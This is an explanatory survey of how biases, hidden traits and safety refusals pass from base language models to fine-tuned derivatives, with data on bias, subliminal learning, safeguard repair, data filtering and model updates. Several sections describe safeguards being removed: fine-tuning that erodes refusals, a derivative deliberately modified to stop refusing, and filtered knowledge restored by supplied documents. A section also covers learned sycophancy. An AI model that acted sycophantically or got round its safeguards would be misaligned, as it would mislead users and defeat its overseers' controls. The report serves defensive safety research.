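More recent work on larger models does find that bias carries over. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences with two occupations and a pronoun, and asked which person the pronoun referred to. For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model chose it when the pronoun was male. The correlation of this measure between the pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version was 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B.

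A high correlation means the pattern of bias stayed the same, even if the amount changed. Instruction tuning reduced Mistral's average bias from 40.9% to 34.1% and Falcon's from 30.9% to 29.5%. The models still treated the same jobs as male, but somewhat less strongly.

Downstream developers who can't retrain a model often try to correct it with instructions in the prompt. Sivakumar and colleagues tested several such prompts, and none worked consistently. The best published method cut the average bias of Meta's Llama 3 8B from about 27% to under 6%, but left the original pattern of bias almost intact in Mistral and Falcon.

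Neither of these correlations proves that the base model caused the bias in its derivative. Pretraining data and fine-tuning data both come from a world with more male surgeons than female ones, so a model could learn the same stereotype separately from each. Steed and colleagues gave this explanation for the weaker correlation they found. To separate the two causes, researchers have to change the fine-tuning data while keeping the base model fixed, then change the base model while keeping the fine-tuning data fixed.

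Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, did this for 32 cognitive biases, irrational habits that psychologists study in people. In the anchoring test, they asked a model what share of a budget it would allocate, with and without first asking whether it would allocate more than 74%. The bias score was the difference between the two answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

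To test whether biases come from the base model or the instruction data, researchers trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of instruction data, three times per set. Models with the same base resembled each other more than models trained on the same data, which suggests that the base model had more influence on the biases. On a standard measure of how cleanly models fall into groups, where 1 is perfect, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by data 0.028 and random grouping 0.014. The result also held for versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that others had fully fine-tuned.

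This is the best evidence here that a base model shapes its derivatives, though 0.104 is a low score and the groups overlap a lot. The experiment also compared only two pairs of base models. Individual biases varied between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, so testing one derivative does not reliably predict the biases of others built on the same base model.

Testing a base model can miss flaws that appear in its derivatives. On a test of whether believable conclusions sway a model's logic, the two pretrained models scored close to zero, at 0.04 and −0.03. After their original fine-tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the fine-tuning data, most of the OLMo derivatives stayed negative and most of the T5 derivatives stayed positive. The tendency apparently came from the base model but barely showed before fine-tuning.

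Other flaws appear mainly after pretraining, such as sycophancy, the habit of going along with whatever a user seems to want. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that pretrained models almost never follow misleading cues from users. After the first stage of fine-tuning, a model in one family dropped answers it knew 57.7% of the time, up from 5.3%. The pretrained models' internal activations contained only a faint trace of the tendency, which later training made three to five times stronger. A hospital that starts from the instruction-tuned version may therefore inherit sycophancy. If it started from the pretrained version, it would avoid the flaw unless its own fine-tuning introduced it.

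A fine-tuned model can also combine biases from its base model with new ones from fine-tuning. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), fine-tuning raised the share of prompts on which Ai2's Olmo 3 7B gave biased answers from 17.8% to 35.8%. The deepest of those biases more often matched an answer the pretrained model already preferred, while the shallower ones were more often new. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models write with more expertise overall but mostly left demographic groups in the same order.

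The fine-tuning method also affects how much of a base model's bias carries over. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) compares two derivatives of E5-Base, a model that turns text into numbers for uses such as matching candidates to jobs. One fine-tuning method barely changed the average bias score across 28 professions, while the other, a form of distillation, lowered it by 0.18. For models that link images and text, *From Global to Local* (2025) found no consistent trend in bias transfer, because models that began with different biases tended to become alike when adapted to the same task.

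A broad pattern of bias usually survives general instruction tuning, but heavy training on one narrow task can largely replace it. The hospital's fine-tuning falls between the two. The hospital could check whether its derivative kept the bias by giving it and the base model the same test transcripts, changing only the patient's sex, and comparing the notes.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Ripple Effect* that some hidden or adversarial weaknesses in a base model also persist in its derivatives. How much they persist varies with the later training. Safeguards, by contrast, are among the things that fine-tuning disturbs most easily.

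### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can pick up a trait from another model's outputs even when those outputs never mention it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student became more likely to say "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

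Subliminal learning occurred reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and researchers have also produced it in small open-weight models from Alibaba and Google. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student model can acquire both the teacher model's traits and other traits related to them.

Subliminal learning usually requires the teacher and student models to share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when both come from the same model. However, a 2026 experiment found some transfer between different models when the training questions covered a wide range of subjects.

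The first-order approximation suggests why a shared base matters. Suppose fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait, so that its weights are B + T, while the student starts at B. On a number sequence x, their outputs differ by about g(x) · T. Training the student to match the teacher moves its weights by a small multiple of (g(x) · T) g(x). The dot product of this step with T is a small multiple of (g(x) · T)², which can't be negative, so a small enough step never moves the student away from the teacher's weights, whatever x contains.

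For example, suppose T is (0.2, 0.1, 0) and g(x) is (1, 0, 0.5), so g(x) · T is 0.2. If the small multiple is one half, the student's weights move by (0.1, 0, 0.05), which takes its first weight halfway to the teacher's. If a liking for cats depends mostly on that weight, the student now has some of that liking. In a model with a different base, the first weight would have a different function, and copying the teacher's outputs would not have this effect.

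This explanation is incomplete, because subliminal learning also happens when the teacher gets its trait from a prompt, in which case its weights are B and there is no T. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to adapters. If that is right, full fine-tuning may not produce it, but adapters are common enough for the effect to still matter.

Suppose the hospital has too few real transcripts and buys artificial ones that another company generated with its own derivative of the same base model. Even if the hospital's doctors read every transcript and find nothing wrong, the hospital's model could still pick up some of the other model's tendencies. A mistake about micrograms is far more specific than a preference for cats and may not pass on this way. But to know what a derivative could have inherited, a developer needs to know which models generated its training data as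 well as which model it started from.

### How separate systems fail together

When many organisations build on one base model, their systems can all inherit the same fault at once. Suppose ten hospitals each have a note-taking model derived from a base model. Any base model has a 5% chance of containing the dosage error, and a derivative of a faulty base keeps it 80% of the time. Each hospital has a 4% chance of a faulty model, whether or not they share a base model.

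If each of ten hospitals uses a different base model, and the faults arise independently, the chance that eight or more have the error is less than one in a billion. If all ten use the same base model, the chance is about 3.4%. The average number of hospitals with the error is 0.4 in both cases, but with a shared base, usually none have it and occasionally nearly all do.

Shared flaws matter most when people rely on one system to catch another's mistakes. A hospital might have a second model check the first one's notes. If both are derivatives of the same base, the checker may miss an error such as "milligrams" written in place of the correct unit. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital could encounter the same error if that hospital also uses a derivative of the base.

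A job candidate whom one employer unfairly rejects can normally apply to another, but even a small bias is harder to escape if every employer's software has it. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that correlated biases in language models lead employers across the board to shut out some groups more often than others. The biases can be modest in any one model. In the pretrained models, candidates' qualifications accounted for 9.3% of the variation in callbacks on average, and demographic details for only 1.5%.

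The study does not establish that a shared base causes the correlation. Its models include Google's Gemma 3, IBM's Granite 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, so some of the correlation may come from similar training data across developers. Later training also changed some biases a great deal, raising Nemotron's gender bias from 3.3% to 9.8%. Using several base models would therefore reduce correlated failure without eliminating it, and derivatives of a single base won't always fail together.

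A shared base model makes it easier to check for a fault once somebody has noticed it. If the first hospital to find the dosage error knows which base model it used, every other hospital with the same base knows what to test for, whereas hospitals with unrelated models would each have to discover their own errors.

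## Whether safeguards in a base model survive fine-tuning

The hospital would like its derivative to inherit the base model's safeguards along with its medical knowledge. Whether it does depends largely on how the developer built the safeguards. Fine-tuning often weakens a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, even when nobody intends it to. It is much less likely to give a model dangerous knowledge that the developer kept out of the pretraining data.

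### Refusing and not knowing

A developer might train a base model to refuse requests such as how to make a virus more infectious. The model would still have whatever it learned about viruses in pretraining. Alternatively, the developer might remove the relevant documents from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns the subject and gives a useless answer when asked.

If a model knows a dangerous subject but refuses to discuss it, the knowledge is already in the base weights, and a small change in how the model starts its replies can be enough to expose it. Fine-tuning a model that never learned the subject would have to teach it, and a few thousand consultation notes wouldn't teach a model virology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues that describes the usual effect of fine-tuning as a minimal "wrapper" around abilities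 the model still has. Later training on a related task can quickly revive those abilities.

### Why harmless training weakens refusals

In 2023 Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a leading model on ordinary instructions and responses. None of these examples were harmful, but the model became more willing to help with harmful requests. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since found the same effect in several families of open-weight models, including when they trained only adapters.

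One likely reason is that such data contains only examples of compliance. Each of the hospital's transcripts comes with a finished note, so training rewards the model for answering and never for declining. On the first-order account of fine-tuning, refusals will shift whenever training changes the weights they depend on.

Some researchers think that refusals depend on a small, distinct part of the weights, and that training on a new task overwrites this part. Others dispute this. Seth and colleagues cite a study which found that changes affecting safety can't be cleanly separated from those affecting ability. If that is right, a repair aimed only at the "safety" weights may miss some of the damage or make the model worse at its task.

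Weaker refusals may do little harm in a note-taker that only receives transcripts. They would matter more if the hospital later used the same model to answer questions from the public.

### Changes during the developer's own training

Developers can weaken refusals too. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested 12 versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. They could do this because Ai2 publishes checkpoints from each stage of training. After pretraining, Ai2 fine-tuned the model on example conversations, then trained it on pairs of better and worse replies, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. The model has two branches, Instruct, which answers directly, and Think, which writes out its reasoning first.

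The researchers gave each version harmful requests from two public test sets, and a Claude model judged whether the final answers gave real help.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Unsafe answers, SORRY-Bench | Unsafe answers, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after example conversations | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after example conversations | 8.9% | 13.8% |
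| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Nearly all the improvement came from the example conversations. Training on pairs of replies then made both branches less safe. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss on SORRY-Bench, but the final Instruct model gave about twice as many unsafe answers on AILuminate as the version from two stages earlier. A hospital that downloads the final version, as most people would, starts with weaker refusals than Ai2 had achieved earlier in training.

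The two branches used different training data, so the table doesn't show that reasoning made Think less safe. Latif and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly with Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four sizes they tried, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% in the version with 1.7 billion weights, although the rise in the largest version could have been chance. Anyone comparing a derivative with its base therefore has to run both with the same settings, or they may blame fine-tuning for a difference caused by the settings.

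### Safety in published derivatives

Most experiments on this question use derivatives that the researchers made themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, November 2026) tested derivatives that other people had published. Its four base models, of one to two billion weights each, had about 2,700 tagged derivatives on Hugging Face. A keyword filter left about 1,300. A language model graded the documentation of each, and Han and Takahashi chose by hand from the best documented. The final 14 models came from only two of the four families, Meta's Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Two of the 14 were the instruction-tuned originals, which served as the standard for the rest.

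They scored each model on refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with hacking, answering harmless requests, and general knowledge and reasoning. The last column shows the effect of a patch they designed to strengthen refusals.

| Average score out of 100 (higher is better) | Original | Derivatives | Derivatives with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusing harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 |
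| Llama, answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Llama, all four scores | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 |
| Qwen, refusing harmful requests | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Qwen, answering harmless requests | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Qwen, all four scores | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

The eight Llama derivatives scored 4.9 points lower on average than the instruction-tuned original on refusing harmful requests, but two of them account for most of the loss. One is the pretrained Llama model, which scored 17.5 points lower. Meta made it before the instruction-tuned original, so its low score isn't evidence of what fine-tuning destroys. The other lost 14.2 points. The remaining six lost just over a point on average, and one of them improved by 6.2 points.

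The Qwen derivatives became slightly safer on average, but they varied even more. One coding model lost 13.5 points. A model for calling software tools gained 18.5 but also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests, so a hospital would be unlikely to consider the change an improvement.

The scores are rough. Three AI models judged the replies by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Some replies that began with a refusal counted as compliance. Someone had deliberately modified one of the Llama derivatives to stop refusing, yet it lost only 1.9 points. This may be because the researchers gave every model the same standing instruction to refuse unsafe requests, or because the tests were too insensitive to detect the change.

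The selection of models also makes the results hard to generalise. People who document their models well may take more care over safety than those who don't, which would make the average loss look too small. Han and Takahashi also chose to include some models that people had intentionally made unsafe, which would have the opposite effect. They accept that their averages do not estimate the loss across all derivatives. They also tested four derivatives each of two larger models. The four derived from an 8-billion-weight Llama became slightly better at refusing harmful requests in general but lost 8.4 points on refusing to help with hacking.

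The study is still good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model refuse much more or much less often. The documentation did not reliably show which models had changed, so a hospital that downloads someone else's derivative would have to test it.

### Patches for fine-tuned models

Han and Takahashi's patch uses the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified, but strengthens it instead of removing it. They find the direction once, in the instruction-tuned original, and apply the same patch to each derivative. If W is a block of the derivative's weights and v is the direction, scaled to length one, the patched block is

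W + λv(vᵀW)

where λ sets the strength. For example, suppose a block produces the activations (3, 4), v is (1, 0) and λ is 0.2. The patched block produces (3.6, 4), so the part along v grows by a fifth and the rest stays the same. The patch needs no training and comes as an adapter, so the hospital could attach it to its note-taker and take it off again if the notes got worse.

On the small Llama models, the patch more than made up for the average loss of refusals, but it recovered only about 55% of the loss across all four scores. On Qwen it recovered 36%. The patch also raised refusals in the original models and in the Qwen derivatives, which had lost none on average. It seems to make any model in the family more cautious rather than restore what a particular derivative lost.

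Three of the eight Llama models got worse overall with the patch. On the derivatives of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, refusals of harmful requests improved by 5.6 points, but the score for answering harmless ones fell by 7.6. Han and Takahashi built and evaluated the patch with different prompts from the same test sets, and did not test it against people trying to get around it.

An older method, RESTA, did about as well overall as the new patch on the small Llama models. It takes the difference in weights between an aligned model and an unaligned one, scales it, and adds it to a derivative's weights, much as Ilharco and colleagues added and subtracted task vectors. RESTA improved refusals of harmful requests less than the patch did, but it didn't make the models refuse harmless requests more often.

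Latif and colleagues used further training to repair the safeguards of VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. Before this training, VibeThinker-3B gave unsafe replies to 15.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for the original model. At each step, their method tries 30 slightly altered copies of the weights, moves towards the ones that behave best, and pulls the model back towards its starting weights to protect its other abilities. Training on just 30 requests, half of them harmless, cut the unsafe rate to 9.9%, while accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one training run on one model. The same Claude model scored both the training and the final test, and the researchers did not properly test whether the repaired model refused more harmless requests.

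Seth and colleagues count more than thirty repair methods and sort them by how they work. What a hospital can use depends on what it has:

- Weight arithmetic takes seconds, but needs the original model and an aligned one to compare it with.
- Training that protects refusals from the start takes hours and needs the fine-tuning data, so only whoever owns the transcripts can use it.
- Unlearning, which trains a finished model to forget something, needs examples of the harmful material.
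- Steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights alone, so it protects only the system that applies it.

Researchers usually test each method on their own damaged model with their own judge, so published results are hard to compare. All of these repairs require the downstream developer to notice the problem and choose to fix it.

### Filtering the pretraining data

With filtering, the developer of the base model does most of the work. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out dangerous biology in two stages. First, software searched each pretraining document for terms such as "pathogen", using a blocklist that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern. For the rest, the researchers trained a small classifier to tell dangerous material from ordinary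 biology.

In the main part of pretraining, the filter dropped every document the blocklist had flagged, 8.4% of the total, without using the classifier. In a shorter final phase, one version of the filter again dropped every flagged document, 9.4% of the total, while another used the classifier to keep the harmless ones and dropped 5.0%. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 GPUs, a small fraction of the compute used for training.

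The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, using the filters for all but one. They tested the models on expert-written questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. On general knowledge and common sense, they did as well as the unfiltered model.

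The filtered models also gained no knowledge of the subject when they were fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles. The researchers fine-tuned another model on the same articles. This one relied on circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its own activations when it processes harmful text, and the safeguard soon stopped working. This comparison is the closest to the hospital's situation because nobody was trying to remove the safeguards.

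The filtered models also substantially resisted deliberate retraining on the missing subject, through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Each attack on the filtered models took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a better-funded attacker could continue for longer. Stephen Casper, one of the study's lead authors, therefore slightly overstates the result when he says in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered models "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even with further training.

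Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered many correctly when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and supplied documents. They point out that anyone who can search for the right paper can also read it, so the model may add little. That is reasonable when someone needs a single fact, but less so when a capable model could combine information from dozens of papers.

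The researchers used school and college questions to check that the models could still answer ordinary biology questions, but they left out virology because it overlapped too much with what they had removed. A hospital with an infectious diseases ward would therefore have to run its own tests of whether a filtered model could still answer questions about its patients' infections.

### Why filtering is harder for some models and subjects

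Filtering did little in OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, and OpenAI has published too little about its filter for outsiders to say why. OpenAI's filter may have missed more documents than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, which was deliberately broad. Large models might also need stricter filters because they learn more from each document or because they can work out missing facts from related ones. Casper and colleagues list both possibilities as open questions.

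Some skills may be impossible to filter out without making the model much less useful. A developer can remove most documents about altering biological viruses with little loss, because few people need a note-taker or a coding assistant that knows how to do it. Hacking is harder to filter out because a programmer who wants to fix a security flaw has to understand how an attacker could exploit it, and fixing and exploiting flaws both rely on ordinary knowledge of code, networks and operating systems. Removing documents that describe attacks might make a model somewhat worse at hacking, but a good programmer can learn much of it without them, and removing everything an attacker could learn from would leave a poor coding assistant. Casper and colleagues consider it unresolved whether filtering can limit skills this closely connected.

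### Removable modules

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model so that its developer could later remove its knowledge of dangerous subjects. The research company AE Studio did the work with Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, adds small groups of weights, or modules, to each layer of the model, with one module for each subject. Training on ordinary text updates the model's general weights. Training on virology text always updates the virology module but updates the general weights only some of the time. Most of what the model learns about virology therefore ends up in the module, which the developer can delete.

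A layer's output is the sum of mᵢEᵢ(h), where h is the input, Eᵢ is the i-th module, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The general module is always on. Because each of the four removable modules can be on or off, one training run yields 16 possible models, whereas a developer using filtering would have to train 16 models separately.

The researchers measured how well each model predicts text on a subject, compared with a standard model trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts the text as well as the standard model did 60% of the way through training. In a small model trained on children's stories, topics whose modules were on scored 0.95 on average. One topic scored 0.61 with its module off, against 0.65 for a model trained without stories on that topic. Larger models, with up to 5 billion weights, were trained on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear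 physics and a rare programming language. With a subject's module off, they also behaved much like models trained without that subject.

GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training data by subject. Removed subjects scored 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering (lower means less of the subject remains). This is probably the most useful result in practice, because nobody can label trillions of tokens perfectly. Once the virology module has begun to specialise, unlabelled virology text tends to train it anyway.

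A developer could delete the dangerous modules before releasing a model openly, and offer the full model to vetted laboratories on its own servers. Dario Amodei mentioned the research in his July statement for Anthropic as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. The researchers also tested a similar approach with adapters, training a model on filtered data and then teaching it each subject through a separate adapter. This worked about as well as GRAM until they switched on several adapters at once.

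So far, there is much less evidence that deletion survives fine-tuning than that filtering does. Roland and colleagues tried to restore each deleted subject with only about half a million tokens, around 600 times fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect that an attacker with far more data could partly restore even filtered knowledge. They haven't tested whether the separation survives instruction tuning, which nearly every released model goes through. In their summary, they add that larger models still predict text on a removed subject better than smaller ones do, although the larger models fall further behind standard models of the same size.

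Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any of its products and may never do so. It also says that some dangerous abilities might be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate. The cybersecurity module in these experiments learned from research papers, so removing it shows that a model can lose some of what is in those papers, but not that a strong programming model would lose the ability to hack.

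### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make a model's weights harder to retrain for harmful purposes by adjusting them during training so that later tampering has less effect. One well-known method, TAR, is expensive and difficult to run. O'Brien and colleagues did not use it because in earlier tests it had withstood fine-tuning poorly and left models less fluent and less capable in other areas. They combined circuit breaking with a related method, latent adversarial training, which trains the model to withstand disturbances to its activations. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles soon undid that combination as well.

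EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study, criticizes the common practice of using safeguards designed for hosted models on open-weight ones. It describes these safeguards as "trivial to bypass via finetuning, even accidentally". A hosted provider can accept a safeguard that further training would undo because it controls who can train the model, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't have that control.

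A safeguard can be worth having even if better training only makes tampering harder and a determined attacker could still remove it. A hospital fine-tuning a model on consultation notes only needs the safeguard to last through a few hours of training. Existing studies often measure how long a safeguard holds against an attack, but much less often whether it survives the ordinary fine-tuning that most downstream developers do.

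## Whether a corrected base model can update existing derivatives

If the developer corrects the dosage error and publishes a new base model, B + U, the hospital's note-taker is still B + D. The hospital can repeat its fine-tuning on the new base or try to transfer the old fine-tuning to it. Both methods have worked in experiments, but these mostly measured skills such as mathematics, and a model can keep its skills while losing a correction.

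### The hospital's options

The hospital doesn't have to use the new base. Its derivative may never have inherited the fault, so the hospital should first test it on transcripts that mention micrograms. If the fault is there, the hospital can fine-tune the derivative on a few hundred examples of correct doses or patch it directly, but the derivative would then miss any other corrections the developer had made.

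| Option | Data needed | Computing cost | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old derivative | None | None | Whether it has the fault |
| Add the old D to the new base | None, but the hospital needs the old base and both models must have the same architecture | Almost none | The fault and all of the note-taking |
| Retrain on the new base | Transcripts and approved notes | A full fine-tuning run | The fault, and notes the old model got right |
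| Train the new base to imitate the old derivative | Transcripts only | A fine-tuning run, plus running the old model on every transcript | The same, and especially whether the new model has copied the fault |

Only the first option spares the hospital from retesting its whole system. Doctors have to check the notes from any new model, and their time could easily cost a hospital with one note-taker more than the computing.

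If the hospital's derivative is an adapter, its base model could change without the hospital deciding to update it. The code that loads an adapter often fetches the base model by name. If the developer replaces the files under that name, the next machine to download them will apply the old adapter to the new base. The hospital can prevent this by specifying the exact version it tested.

### Adding the old fine-tuning to the new base

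In the toy model, adding D to the new base works. The old base was (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), D is (0.1, 0, −0.1) and U is (0, 0.3, 0), so the sum of all three is (0.6, −0.9, 1.9). The score for writing "milligrams" was 1.2 in the old base. To first order, U lowers it by 1.5 and D raises it by 0.01, which gives −0.29, so the model writes the right unit. U does not affect the score for headings, so the notes keep them.

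Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried this on real models. They subtracted an old base's weights from those of its fine-tuned version to get D, then added D to a newer base without further training. Their main experiment used the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. D was the difference between the pretrained Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.0 Instruct, Meta's own instruction-tuned version. They gave each model ten tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and following instructions.

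| Model | Average of ten tests | Following instructions | Mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old derivative (Llama 3.0 Instruct) | 49.8 | 76.6 | 28.8 |
| New base (pretrained Llama 3.1) | 36.8 | 36.4 | 19.3 |
| New base plus old D | 51.2 | 83.3 | 29.9 |
| Meta's own new derivative (Llama 3.1 Instruct) | 55.2 | 80.5 | 50.3 |

Lin and colleagues emphasise the 46.9-point gain in following instructions, but that figure comes from comparing the sum with a base that had not been trained to follow instructions. A hospital with a working derivative should compare the sum with that derivative instead. On that comparison, moving to the new base raised the average by 1.4 points, while Meta's new instruction tuning raised it by 5.4.

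These results show that the effects of D can persist when the base changes, but they give little evidence about whether the effects of U persist when D is added. The two pretrained versions of Llama had almost the same average score, 36.5 and 36.8, so U contained hardly any improvement on these tests that could have been kept or lost when D was added.

A second experiment by the same team is more informative and closer to the hospital's situation. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages, added each D to Llama 3.1 Instruct, and tested general knowledge in each language.

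| Language | Old base | Old derivative | New base | New base plus old D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 23.1 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 23.3 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| Turkish | 30.8 | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |

Sinhala is the best evidence here that an improvement in the base can survive, although Lin and colleagues consider it the case where the method offered no advantage, because the new base alone already scored higher than the old derivative. Meta's update had raised the base's Sinhala score by 9.7 points, and adding the old D lowered it by less than one point. In Turkish, the update had made the base slightly worse, and D made up for it. However, the Sinhala result covers only one language and one skill, and a rise of nearly ten points is much easier to detect than the disappearance of a rare mistake.

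### Why the sum can fail

The first-order approximation assumes that the effects of D and U add up. In a real model, each layer works on the output of the one before it, so weights are multiplied together and a change in one can alter the effect of a change in another.

Suppose a model's output is the product of two weights, initially 1 and 2, so the output is 2. The derivative's change, D, adds 1 to the second weight, which raises the output to 1 × 3 = 3, a gain of 1. The base correction, U, adds 1 to the first weight, which raises the original output to 2 × 2 = 4, a gain of 2. Applying both changes gives 2 × 3 = 6, a gain of 4 rather than the 3 you would get by adding the separate gains. If the model writes a correct note only when the output is below 5, the old derivative and the corrected base both pass, but the model with both changes fails.

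In general, if the weights are a and b, U adds u to the first and D adds d to the second, the new output is

(a + u)(b + d) = ab + ub + ad + ud

Neither change produces the last term, ud, on its own. This term shrinks quickly as the changes get smaller. If D and U each add 0.1 instead of 1, the separate gains are 0.1 and 0.2, and the gain from both is 0.31, so the extra is only 0.01. A small correction to the base is therefore more likely than a large update to combine well with old fine-tuning.

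Lin and colleagues looked for the method's limits using five checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo 2 7B, treated as successive versions of a base model. Three came from the main part of pretraining and two from a later phase that used higher-quality, more technical text. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples and applied each resulting D to the other checkpoints.

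The last checkpoint solved 65.5% of a set of school mathematics problems before any fine-tuning. With D from the checkpoint just before it, it solved 77.1%, slightly more than the 75.5% it solved after direct fine-tuning. With D from the earliest checkpoint, it solved only 19.6%, even though that D was also meant to improve its mathematics, came from the same training data and fitted the architecture.

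They conclude that transfer works best when the two bases are close together and linearly connected. Two models, A and C, are linearly connected if every mixture (1 − t)A + tC, with t between 0 and 1, also performs well. If performance collapses for some mixtures, the two models probably use their weights differently, and a change fitted to one may not suit the other. A hospital could roughly check this before trying to move D by averaging the old and new bases and testing the result.

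The checkpoints also differed in ability, and Lin and colleagues think stronger models make better use of transferred fine-tuning. With only five checkpoints, the effects of closeness and ability are hard to separate.

Updating is harder if the developer retrains the base from a new random start. The new base may learn the same skills but store them in different weights, so D would change the wrong ones. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) describes a way to align two versions so that fine-tuning can move between them without new training or data. It also warns that people need to keep monitoring and validating models they update this way, particularly in critical uses. A note-taker that records doses is clearly a critical use.

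### Old adapters on changed bases

An adapter already stores the difference between the derivative's weights and the base's in a separate file, so moving it to a new base requires no subtraction. If the new base has the same architecture, the software will load the old adapter without an error, whether or not the combination works.

*PortLLM* (2024) recommends applying old adapters to the updated base. It reports that, across seven tasks, they performed about as well there as newly trained ones, and sometimes better. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) dispute that this is reliable. They trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on a broad test of knowledge, then continued pretraining the base on biomedical papers, shopping reviews, computer science papers and news, one after the other. After every stage, the old adapter did worse on the changed base than it had on the original.

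Using the adapter still gave better results than using none. However, Xu and colleagues report that the original base without an adapter scored 26% on this test, about what guessing would give on four-choice questions, whereas Lin and colleagues measured 67% for the same model. The base may have scored low mainly because it didn't answer in the expected format. If so, much of what the adapter preserved was the ability to use that format.

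The old adapter lost the least performance after the fourth stage, even though the base model had by then received the most additional training. Xu and colleagues suggest this happened because the news articles resembled Llama's original training data. An update's content seems to matter as well as the length of training.

The distance between a derivative's weights and its base's may help predict whether a correction to the base will carry over. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026), researchers trained an adapter that helped a base model follow longer chains of references, then applied it to later models made from that base. Models whose weights were close to the base's kept most of the benefit, while more distant ones could lose a lot of it. Anyone with both sets of weights can calculate this distance before testing the adapter. But the researchers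 used one fixed adapter and one answer format, so they do not claim to know which kinds of later training caused the loss.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how replacing a base model affects individual users whose preferences are learned by an adapter on their phone. The phone's manufacturer can replace the base model in a software update. Apple changed its on-device model at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026, and its documentation ties each adapter to one version. The researchers trained adapters for 19 people, who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films, to predict which of 15 tags a person would choose. They then replaced the base, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with two newer models. One was a refresh with the same architecture. The other, Qwen3.5-4B, had a different architecture, so the old adapter did not fit.

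| Method | Accuracy after refresh | Right answers lost | Accuracy after new architecture | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old adapter on the old base, for comparison | 58.9% | – | 58.9% | – |
| Copy the old adapter | 51.6% | 23% | Impossible | – |
| Use a new adapter without the person's data | 44.5% | 37% | 46.7% | 38% |
| Retrain on the person's films and tags | 58.3% | 17% | 61.2% | 15% |
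| Imitate the old model on the person's films | 58.1% | 13% | 59.5% | 15% |

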